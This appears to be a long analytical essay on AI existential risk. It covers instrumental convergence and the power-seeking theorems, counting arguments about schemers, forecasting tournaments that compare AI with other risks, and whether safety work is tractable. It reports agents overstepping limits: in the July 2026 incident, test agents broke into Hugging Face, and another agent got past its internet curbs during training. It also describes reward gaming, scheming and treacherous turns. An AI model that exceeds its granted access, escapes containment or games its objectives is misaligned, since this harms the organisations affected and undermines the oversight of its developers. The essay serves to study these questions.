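In the arguments of Bostrom and Carlsmith, the AI system has its own motive for seeking power, whereas when a group uses AI to attack, the motive comes from people. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, the system's motive would arise because the same means serve very different goals. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's short version, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". Even a robot that cares only about coffee has a reason to stay switched on. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a more modest example from Atari games, where staying alive helps both a program that aims to finish the game and one that aims to satisfy its curiosity.

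### Useful, sought, or sought at any cost

Bostrom says that certain things would improve an agent's chances of achieving its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations, and infers that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Thorstad separates the two halves of this statement and adds a third claim, which the catastrophe needs:

- *Goal Realization*: some things, such as money or computing power, would help with a wide range of goals.
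- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

An agent with several goals may find power useful and still refuse to sacrifice everything else for it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Hardly anyone tries to rule the world, and for most people the reason isn't only that they would fail.

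The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, adds that pursuing power has drawbacks. Being a billionaire might help him, but he isn't likely to try to become one, since he values his time more. A system whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to gather resources first, because that would delay the milk. Some reply that the drawbacks would be small for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a drawback is whatever the agent doesn't want, so the reply assumes something about its desires. He is right about sacrifices, but his answer is less convincing about the risk of failure, which he also counts as a drawback, because a more capable agent would fail less often, whatever it wanted.

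Even the weakest claim may need more support. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Nate Sharadin argues that Bostrom's argument requires an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. Sharadin considers two such accounts and argues that neither supports a dangerous version of the instrumental convergence thesis.

### The power-seeking theorems

Several researchers have tried to prove instrumental convergence mathematically. The best-known attempt, *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) by Alexander Turner and colleagues, defines power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals.

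Suppose a system can press one of two buttons. The first shuts it down for good. The second opens a room with three doors, and the system can go through any one of them and stay there. Nobody knows what the system values, so we assign each of the four outcomes a value at random, independently and from the same distribution. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the best, so the first button is the right choice one time in four and the second is right the other three.

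The theorem does not depend on one particular way of drawing the values. Any four different values, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest value in six of them, and the other 18 favour the second button. More generally, Turner and colleagues prove that if the futures that one action opens up include a relabelled copy of the futures that another opens up, and no other action leads to either set, then at least as many rearrangements of the values favour the first action as the second. They call this a tendency for optimal behaviour to keep options open. Shutdown usually counts as a single state that the system can never leave, so most rearrangements favour avoiding it.

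Their measure of a situation's power is:

power = (1 − γ) ÷ γ × average of (best achievable total reward − reward now)

The average is over the possible sets of values, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, is how much each future step counts relative to the step before it. If each value in the example is drawn at random from between 0 and 1, with every number equally likely, shutdown has a power of 0.5, the average of a single draw. The room with three doors has a power of 0.75, the average of the best of three draws. In this sense, a system has more power if it is better placed to get whatever it turns out to value.

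The original result covers only systems that always choose optimally, which no real system does. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended it to any decision procedure that depends on the expected utility of outcomes. Critics therefore can't dismiss the theorems merely because real systems make mistakes.

### From keeping options open to taking control

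Thorstad accepts the mathematics but argues that it doesn't show that systems are likely to want to disempower humanity, even though a system that already wanted to would have a reason to resist shutdown. The step from avoiding shutdown to taking resources from everyone else is a conjecture that Turner and colleagues offer without proof. Power as they define it is also compatible with any goal, so a system could gain power in this sense by putting itself in the best possible position to save the whales.

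Wanting to keep its options open may not even give an AI a reason to get rid of people. Gallow points out that other agents tend to force more decisions on it, so a future without them might offer it fewer choices.

Thorstad's second objection is an example he calls Dreamland. Suppose engineers replace the single shutdown state with nine harmless internal activities, such as counting sheep, and the system can never leave once it enters. Dreamland now has nine outcomes and the alternatives have three, so by the same count as before, Dreamland is best three times in four. If defenders of the theorems accept this, they have an easy solution to the shutdown problem. If they reply that a sophisticated system would value counting sheep about the same as being off, they give up the assumption behind the three-in-four figure, that every outcome gets its own independent value.

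This is a strong objection to using the theorems as a forecast, but it doesn't refute Russell's point about coffee. A system can't fetch coffee from Dreamland, so if it has a definite goal in the outside world, it has a reason to avoid shutdown, however many states its designers place after shutdown. To predict whether it would act on that reason, though, we would need to know what the goal is and how much it matters compared with obeying the people in charge, and we can't learn either by counting outcomes.

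The third objection is that a system acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. Thorstad imagines meeting an old lady who needs help crossing the street. He gives helping her a value of 1 and robbing her a value of −100. If blackmail and murder were added as options, most ways of shuffling the values would favour a crime. But the longer list doesn't make him any more likely to commit one, because his genes and upbringing did not assign his values at random. Training doesn't assign a system's values at random either. If nine out of ten trained systems valued shutting down on request above everything else, adding more alternatives would not change that proportion. The real proportion might be much lower, but one would have to study training to find out.

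### Random goals produce only three biases

Gallow grants the assumption that Thorstad rejects. He imagines an ideally rational superintelligence with desires drawn at random from all possible desires, so nobody has reason to think it would prefer one future to another. If it has two options, it is equally likely to prefer either one, however they differ. He finds three biases when it has three or more options or faces a series of decisions.

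The first is towards actions that leave less to chance. The expected value of an action with many possible results is an average of many random numbers, so it is usually middling. The value of an action with one certain result depends on a single number, which is more often very high or very low. The more certain action is therefore more likely to be either the best or the worst. The effect can be small. In Gallow's illustration, the probabilities of choosing three such actions are about 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

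The second bias is towards keeping its present desires. Suppose the system can either keep them and later choose between two prizes, or change them so that it will choose the first prize. It gets the better of two random values if it keeps its desires, but only one random value if it changes them. If all three values come from the same distribution, keeping them is best two times in three. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute even this item on Bostrom's list, arguing in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

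The third bias is towards choices that allow more choices later. If a system is shown ten prizes, one a day, and the game ends when it takes one, it should take the first only if that is the best of the ten, so a system with random desires should wait nine times in ten. This resembles the result of Turner and colleagues, but Gallow shows that it isn't a bias towards survival. Suppose a system can either end a game safely or play Russian roulette, and each time it survives it faces the same choice again. Roulette may lead to more choices, so a system with random desires is more likely to play than to take the safe option.

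None of the three biases is a general tendency to gather resources, improve technology or control people. A plan to exterminate humanity might leave a lot to chance, because it would depend on how people responded. Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". Someone asked to choose a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to say either.

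*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) partly defends convergence. It accepts that in many situations options can't be usefully ranked by power, so knowing that power is useful doesn't help predict what a system will do. The prediction improves if systems have opportunities to gain absolute or nearly absolute power. That makes sense, since an agent with near-total control faces few trade-offs. But the argument then depends on whether capability would ever bring such opportunities, which Narayanan and Kapoor doubt.

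### Can one count the possible goals?

Another version of the argument is based on the range of systems that training could produce. A "schemer" is a system that behaves well in training so that it can pursue some other aim later. Carlsmith argues that a great many goals could lead a system to scheme, while only fairly specific goals would lead it to behave well without scheming. On this view, there are more possible schemers, so other things equal, we should expect training to produce one.

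Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parody. In one experiment, researchers trained a neural network to add four-digit numbers by showing it 992 of the 100 million possible problems. A function that gets those 992 right could give almost any answers to the rest, so the functions that get most of the rest wrong vastly outnumber the others. The network learned to add, although by Carlsmith's reasoning it should have failed on new problems.

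Other researchers have deliberately produced such bad solutions by training networks that fit their training data almost perfectly but scored less than 53 per cent on new examples, where chance was 50. Ordinary training on the same kind of task produced a network that scored 98.5 per cent, even though many bad ones lay close by, so training clearly favours some solutions over others.

Belrose and Pope also doubt that an AI system has a separate goal that could be anything. They imagine a hospital program that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one a second program rates as least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. If it searched through vastly more plans, they would expect it to find ones that fool the rating program, such as cleaning the operating theatre forever and never operating, rather than start blackmailing the hospital to prevent lawsuits. They put the probability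 that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. That seems far too confident. Refuting the main argument for scheming removes a reason to expect it, but odds that low need positive evidence that training disfavours it.

Several commenters on the essay, including Evan Hubinger, propose a better version of the count. They argue for counting the settings of a network's parameters, or the programs it could implement, and giving simpler ones more weight. A simple rule such as addition corresponds to far more settings than a list of arbitrary answers, so this count correctly predicts that networks generalise. It doesn't predict that they will acquire the goals people intended, since the simplest goal that fits the training may be a different one. One commenter adds that a capable enough system could score well in training with any goal, because it would see that good answers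 serve its purpose, but concedes that the count provides negligible evidence if systems can't plan this way.

The weight given to each goal still needs a basis. A forum post from May 2026, *counting arguments in ai safety*, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, in which someone draws a straight line at random across a circle containing an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The probability that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if its two ends are picked at random, 1/2 if its midpoint is picked at random along a radius, and 1/4 if its midpoint is picked at random from anywhere in the circle. Drawing a line "at random" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the method, and the same is true of choosing a goal at random.

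A commenter objected that almost any way of selecting goals would rarely produce friendly ones, unless someone deliberately built friendliness in. The reply was that only a vanishing fraction of possible DNA sequences would produce an animal with legs, yet evolution produces legs readily. Nobody knows how hard it is to set up a training process that produces harmless systems as reliably. Both sides accept that counting possible goals provides some evidence, and that the details of training should matter much more.

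### What training rewards

Training does sometimes produce the wrong goals. Thorstad describes a program that its designers rewarded for leaving few tomato plants that looked dry. It put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Another learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. A commenter under Belrose and Pope's essay mentions a third, which was supposed to collect a coin but learned to run to the right because the coin was always there. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training rounds fixed the problem.

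Thorstad thinks these failures are too small, and the systems too simple, to support a forecast of catastrophe. A system that slightly overvalues green tea has the wrong goals, but to cause a catastrophe, a system would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or value something else so much that it outweighed this concern. He argues that language models understand instructions too well for that. Russell imagined a superintelligence that gives everyone tumours to test cancer drugs as fast as possible. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, by then an old model, whether it would do this if curing cancer quickly were its only aim. It refused, giving sensible moral reasons.

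The answer shows that the model can recognise a monstrous plan when someone describes it. It is weaker evidence about what an agent will do during hours of work on a difficult task, when nobody asks the question.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* gives a reason to worry that does not depend on counting. Power often helps a system get rewarded results, so penalising power-seeking may teach the system to seek power discreetly or when nobody is watching closely, as Christiano describes for cheating. The paper also cites a 2023 finding that language models trained to maximise their score in games took the most power-seeking actions. If this is right, training could favour power-seeking even though training does not select behaviour at random.

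### Agents that left their tests in 2026

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and published its findings on 26 August. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be understanding how the test's scoring program worked, rather than stealing the answers.

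There were other cases:

- Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). It disclosed a fourth incident in September.
- On 20 September an OpenAI agent got past limits on its internet access during training and consulted an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped the training run.
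- The UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra in a full simulation, with OpenAI's filters against hacking switched off. In 29.2 per cent of runs, the model completed an attack that nobody had requested on targets outside its task, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

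These cases support what Thorstad calls Goal Pursuit. In the Hugging Face case, agents gained access and information that nobody had given them, apparently because these would help them do well on a test. The cases also count against his confidence that better moral understanding will keep systems from pursuing a badly specified goal by unacceptable means. His paper appeared in June, before the companies disclosed these cases.

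These cases provide much less support for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. An agent that breaks into a company to learn how a test is scored has far exceeded its permission, but it is still trying to do well in the test. METR's conclusion about motive does not suggest that the agents wanted control of anything after the test. Several of the cases also began with instructions to hack something, so they are weak evidence of how often an agent doing office work would behave this way. In Anthropic's misconfigured tests, some models may have mistaken real organisations for practice targets, which would be a serious error but poor evidence of a desire for power.

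METR may have misread the motive. Investigators can read the agents' messages to one another and their reasoning, but these may not reveal everything that influenced them. Researchers could repeat the test and give the agents a full description of the scoring program at the start. If the agents only wanted to understand the program, most of the break-ins should stop. Researchers could also give the same model many unrelated tasks and look for behavior that recurs across them but helps with none, such as saving copies of itself where its developers wouldn't look. Such behavior would be good evidence that the system has a lasting aim of its own, but not finding any would be weaker evidence against one, since a system capable of Bostrom's treacherous turn might wait until the tests were over.

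But a system may not need an aim of its own to become dangerous. The agents in these tests had tasks that ended. If a company told an agent to increase the company's market share year after year, the agent would have a lasting reason to keep its access, money and influence, and to avoid being shut down. Whether it would go as far as disempowering people depends on how much weight it gave to the limits its owners set. In July, about 700 agents gave too little weight to the limits their owners had set.

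## How reliable are the estimates that rank AI above other risks?

An AI system may seek power and still be a smaller danger than a virus or a nuclear arsenal. The best-known set of probabilities for comparing such dangers is in *The Precipice* (2020), a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the following hundred years at about:

- 1 in 10 from AI
- 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics
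- 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war, and the same from climate change
- 1 in 10,000 from natural pandemics

Ord wrote that these numbers should be accurate only to the order of magnitude. He also expected people to take the risks more seriously in future, so the numbers are lower than they would be if he had assumed nobody would respond.

In 2023, 2,778 researchers who had published at the main AI conferences answered a survey by the research group AI Impacts. Katja Grace and colleagues describe the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. One question asked for the probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, and the median answer was 5 per cent. Other respondents were asked only about such outcomes caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, and their median was 10 per cent. A narrower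 event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so the answers probably depended on the wording.

Only 17 per cent of the researchers invited to the previous survey, in 2022, took part, and people who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply. Even with a representative sample, the survey would be little help in ranking AI against other risks, because respondents gave no estimates for pandemics or nuclear war.

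### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute asked about all these dangers in one exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. It recruited 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about the near future. According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, participants worked in teams and could win prizes for good written reasons. Because nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to award a prize, the institute rewarded people for predicting one another's answers to the long-range questions.

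The median superforecaster put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, at 4 per cent for nuclear war, 2.13 per cent for AI and 1.8 per cent for pandemics. For extinction, defined as a world population below 5,000, AI came first at 0.38 per cent, ahead of nuclear war at 0.074 per cent and pandemics at 0.012 per cent. Alexander (2023) suggests in *The Extinction Tournament* that AI ranks first for extinction because it could hunt down survivors, while a nuclear war would probably spare some people in bunkers and on remote islands.

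The AI experts were much more worried. Their median estimates, from about thirty people, were 12 per cent for a catastrophe caused by AI and 3 per cent for extinction. A quarter of them put the risk of extinction at 0.25 per cent or less, and another quarter put it at 12 per cent or more.

Several features of the tournament may have raised the experts' estimates. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that has long treated AI as a priority, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Half of the experts dropped out before the end, so those who stayed may have been unusually interested in extinction. The background material for the AI question listed seven earlier estimates, four of them exactly 5 per cent, which may have drawn answers towards that figure.

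The Forecasting Research Institute found a far larger effect when it surveyed the public. People who answered in percentages gave a median chance of extinction of 5 per cent. Among those asked for odds and shown examples of very rare events, the median was 1 in 15 million. An employee of the institute, commenting under its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), expected a smaller effect on superforecasters, who are used to small probabilities, and on experts, who already had views. That seems likely, but even a hundredth of the effect would be enough to change the ranking.

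### When AI comes first

The table below ranks the three dangers under different views of AI. The sceptical row uses the critic Fodor's estimate for AI, which Hadshar lists, and the superforecasters' figures for the other two dangers. The worried row for extinction uses Ord's figures, which cover all existential catastrophes, not only extinction, and run to 2120. The worried row for catastrophe uses the AI experts' figure for AI and the superforecasters' figures for the other two.

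| Outcome | View of AI | AI | Pandemics | Nuclear war | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Sceptical | 0.0005% | 0.012% | 0.074% | Nuclear war, pandemics, AI |
| Extinction | Middle | 0.38% | 0.012% | 0.074% | AI, nuclear war, pandemics |
| Extinction | Worried | 10% | 3.3% | 0.1% | AI, pandemics, nuclear war |
| Over a tenth of humanity dies | Middle | 2.13% | 1.8% | 4% | Nuclear war, AI, pandemics |
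| Over a tenth of humanity dies | Worried | 12% | 1.8% | 4% | AI, nuclear war, pandemics |

If the superforecasters are right about nuclear war and pandemics, AI is the leading extinction risk for anyone who puts its chance of causing extinction above about 1 in 1,350. To rank it first as a cause of catastrophe, they would have to put its chance of causing one above 1 in 25. People can therefore consider AI the greatest extinction risk without thinking it the most likely cause of a billion deaths. People with low enough estimates would rank other risks above AI on both measures. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the spread in the tournament's forecasts, finds that at the very optimistic end, nuclear war is more likely than AI to cause extinction.

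The ranking also depends on how far ahead the forecasts look. For 2030, the median superforecaster thought nuclear war was fifty times as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe and ten times as likely to cause extinction. AI moved ahead of nuclear war on extinction only in the forecasts for 2050.

The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Alexander notes that on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the estimated chance of an AI catastrophe rose from 6 to 15 per cent between the summers of 2022 and 2023. The same proportional rise would take the superforecasters' estimate from 2.13 to about 5 per cent and put AI ahead of nuclear war. But when the institute asked a few of its forecasters again in May 2023, most had not changed their minds.

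### The Delphi study of June 2026

A newer study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), collected far more expert judgements but compared AI risks only with one another. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed the three rounds, held between September and November 2025. For each of 24 risks, the experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one.

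These five risks had the highest average severity if companies and governments take no additional measures:

| Risk | Average severity (out of 5) | Chance of catastrophic harm, 2025–2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

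The order within the top five means very little, since the averages differ by at most 0.05. The percentages can't be added up either, because the categories overlap. An AI that helped someone make a bioweapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

The Delphi estimates are high partly because the threshold for catastrophic harm is low: more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or equally grave damage to something like democracy. In the 2022 tournament, where a catastrophe had to kill about 800 million people, AI experts gave only a 0.35 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage in 2005, and Covid-19 killed several million people. Hurricanes and pandemics might well rank above most of the 24 AI risks on the Delphi scale, but the study did not ask its panel about them.

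Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts specialise in AI risk, have no record of accurate forecasting, and may have volunteered because they were concerned about it. Of the 826 people invited by email or through colleagues, 20 per cent completed the survey. The experts also disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophic outcomes are, especially for risks without historical precedent, such as AI systems pursuing the wrong goals. The study is more useful for choosing between AI problems than for deciding whether AI should take priority over nuclear war.

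### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not act on any estimate of existential risk from AI. They ask how a forecaster could justify such an estimate to a sceptic.

A forecaster might estimate the risk from AI using a set of similar cases, called a reference class, as an insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Forecasters have tried the extinction of animal species and the Industrial Revolution as reference classes for AI, but neither shows whether people could build a superintelligence or would lose control of it.

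A good theory could make up for the lack of cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to larger ones, and physicists can estimate how much dust a large one would throw up. For AI, some researchers have tried to calculate how much computing power human-level intelligence needs by comparing computers with brains. Narayanan and Kapoor find the assumptions much weaker than those about asteroids, and the calculation does not address whether people would stay in control.

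Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's track record is a poor test of whether they overestimate rare risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the exact probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1 per cent. The second overstates a one-in-a-million danger ten-thousandfold, but such a danger so rarely occurs that the error barely affects their score. Telling the two apart would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. The first rule also sets an infinite penalty for giving zero probability to something that then happens, so unsure forecasters have a reason to give higher estimates.

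Narayanan and Kapoor add that people who think AI is immensely powerful are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They don't object to forecasts of AI progress or its economic effects, which others can check. But they think a government that restricts people's freedom, for example by banning the open release of AI models, owes the public a better justification than a guess. They still list the essay among the foundations of their work.

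The argument about track records is very hard to answer, and it is a good reason not to treat 3 per cent as a measurement. But much of it also applies to the risks AI is ranked against. Alexander observes that the tournament's two groups broadly agreed where there was plenty of past data, as with natural pandemics and global warming, and disagreed about global nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. There is no reference class for a nuclear war that kills a tenth of humanity, either. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, nobody can rank these dangers reliably, so their argument doesn't support ranking AI below the others.

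They are also less thorough about the reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk. They say they find those reasons less persuasive and leave them aside because the burden of proof falls on people who want restrictions. That may be a fair rule for deciding who must justify a law, but it isn't evidence about whether the estimates are too high.

### Can a government avoid estimating?

Molly Hickman, who worked on the tournament and was at Metaculus when she wrote *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024), replied that probabilities let others see who has been consistently right about AI, and that they complement scenarios and verbal predictions. Her point about accountability works well for AI progress, but it doesn't solve the problem of rare events.

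A stronger reply is that refusing to estimate the risk is also a judgement. A government that spends heavily on preparing for pandemics and nothing on AI has in effect decided that AI is less likely to cause a disaster, or that the money would do less good there, even if no official writes down a number. One commenter under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asked how they could be so unsure of the risk and yet write that restricting AI would probably increase it. Narayanan and Kapoor also joke that a regulator's estimate of 15 per cent was about a thousand times too high for her to call herself an optimist. That would put their limit for optimism near 0.015 per cent, so they do seem to find the size of the number informative.

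Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a wide range of possible risks and would do some good even if the risk were negligible. This is sensible, but the same commenter asked whether such policies should also work if the risk is high. A range from 0.01 to 10 per cent is much easier to defend than a single figure, and it can help identify which decisions depend on how high the risk is within that range. Security at AI laboratories may be worth paying for across the whole range, while a ban on training larger models may be worthwhile only if the risk is close to 10 per cent.

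Anyone estimating a risk should also specify what they assume people are doing about it. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an impact on the assumption that nobody deflects the asteroid. AI has no equally clear baseline, because companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making them useful. For this reason, Saeri and colleagues asked experts about two scenarios. The estimated chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5 to about 12 per cent when the experts assumed practical, cost-effective precautions, though they may not all have imagined the same precautions.

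### Who has been right so far

The institute has now scored the 38 tournament questions, out of 172, whose answers are known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports how much probability each group gave to what AI then achieved:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
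| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. Williams takes the Olympiad result as a sign that people who expect fast progress have the better record of predicting AI capabilities. He adds that Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario of AI up to 2026 has held up surprisingly well.

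But forecasts of rapid progress have failed too. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that medical schools should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, yet hospitals still employ them. In the tournament, both groups expected much faster progress in green technology than occurred. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The experts expected more change than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about carbon capture. Their better results on AI may therefore come partly from a general expectation of rapid change, as well as from knowledge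 of the subject.

Checking forecasts early also tends to reveal the mistakes of people who underestimated progress first. A forecast that something is decades away is proved wrong as soon as it happens, while a forecast that it will happen by 2030 can't be proved wrong until 2030 is over. The experts gave a 9 per cent chance, and the superforecasters 1 per cent, that Bostrom would say by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists.

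Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The institute found no significant correlation between a person's accuracy on these questions and their estimate of any long-term risk. The Olympiad result is a good reason to distrust the superforecasters' sense of how fast AI improves, but a much weaker reason to distrust their view that very capable AI would probably leave humanity alive. This is because the two groups disagreed about that even when asked to assume rapid progress. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked for the chance of extinction by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2070. Under that assumption, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225 to 1 per cent, and the experts' from 2 to 6 per cent.

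Skill at predicting other people's answers may also indicate whose estimates to trust. Participants who were better at this gave lower estimates of every risk. The top fifth of the AI experts, only five people, put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.24 per cent, less than a tenth of the median for all the AI experts. The superforecasters were better at this task mainly because they predicted other superforecasters well, and Hadshar notes that they are a small group who often talk to one another.

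### Why months of argument changed so few minds

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that neither side changed the other's views much during four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments. The format may have contributed. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, thought that 59 questions spread the debate too thinly and that it should have focused on a few points, such as how suddenly AI would pass the human level.

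The institute tried something closer to this in 2023, when it brought together 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical. Josh Rosenberg and colleagues published the results in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. Neither group changed its views much, and by the end the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20 per cent, while the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent.

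The participants looked for questions with answers due by 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, they expected the answer to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only one point. That figure averages over both possible answers, so a clear yes might narrow the gap more.

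Much of the disagreement was about more than AI. The sceptics reasoned from how slowly the world usually changes and how often extreme predictions fail, while the worried group reasoned from the many species that died out after more intelligent humans arrived. Both approaches are reasonable, and a few years of evidence about AI models will not show which is the better guide to something that has never happened.

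The groups' estimates were much closer for the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance, and the worried group 40 per cent, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. The estimates were closer partly because this list of harms is longer. But many of the sceptics apparently expected the worst of the danger from AI to come well after this century.

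## Can work done now reduce the risk?

If the worst of the danger from AI lies well beyond this century, research done today may come too early to help. People who expect the danger within a few years sometimes worry that the problem is too hard to solve in time. In either case, work on AI risk could be a poor use of another researcher or another million dollars, even if AI is among the gravest threats to humanity.

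The value of a little more work on a risk is roughly:

value of the next unit of work = stakes × probability × share of the risk removed by that unit

The last term is the risk's tractability. Consider two invented risks, each of which would kill all eight billion people alive:

| Risk | Probability | Share removed by the next $10 million | Lives saved in expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 1 part in 100,000 | 8,000 |
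| B | 1% | 1 part in 1,000 | 80,000 |

One risk can be ten times as likely as another, while money spent on the less likely one does ten times as much good. The share of a risk that extra money removes usually falls as a field grows, because researchers do the easiest useful work first. Extra work can also increase the risk, for instance if safety research teaches companies how to build more powerful systems.

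Research may also reduce the risk more if it is done later. Suppose a year of research would remove one part in 10,000 of a risk today, but one part in 1,000 in ten years' time, when engineers have systems that resemble the dangerous ones. It is then better to save the money and wait, unless the chance that the danger arrives before then is more than 90 per cent. The case for waiting is weaker if today's research trains the people and builds the tools that later research will need.

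### The case that the work is premature

Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he then helped to run, would not recommend donating to the institute, which later became MIRI. The institute wanted a theory that would let engineers give a superintelligence goals in harmony with human ones. Holden Karnofsky thought that reducing threats of extinction was a promising cause. If the only doubts had been about how soon advanced AI would come, how powerful it would be and whether it would attack people, he would have found the institute's case strong. He objected to the work itself, for three reasons:

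- *Nobody could test the theory.* Even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked it, he put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can try them out and correct them.
- *It would probably prove irrelevant.* He thought it more than 90 per cent likely that the distinction between "friendly" and "unfriendly" goals would look meaningless or unimportant once people knew what advanced AI was like. Some of the institute's work reminded him of designing Facebook before the internet.
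- *It aimed at the wrong kind of AI.* Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, but it does not drive the car. Karnofsky expected advanced AI to work as a tool in the same way, and thought such a tool could help solve the safety problem. By preparing to build agents, which act on their own conclusions, the institute might be raising the risk.

Karnofsky had raised the point about timing a year earlier, in a conversation with Jaan Tallinn that GiveWell (2011) recorded. Tallinn, who supported the institute, hoped for research on "tripwires" that would shut down an AI if it behaved unexpectedly. He conceded that no one knew how long it would be before anyone might need them, and Karnofsky answered that this was exactly his issue.

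Karnofsky (2016) recalled that most of the MIRI supporters he met argued instead that its goal was so important that even an infinitesimal chance of success would make it the best charity. Like Bostrom's argument from expected value, this one needs some reason to think the work would help at all, and Karnofsky thought the work might do harm.

Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google's deep-learning team, said in 2015 that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. His comparison assumes there will be plenty of warning, since Mars can't become overpopulated until many people live there. Stuart Russell instead compared AI development to moving all of humanity to Mars before working out what anyone would breathe. By 2024 Ng was campaigning against a California AI safety bill, arguing that governments should regulate harmful uses of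 AI rather than the technology itself.

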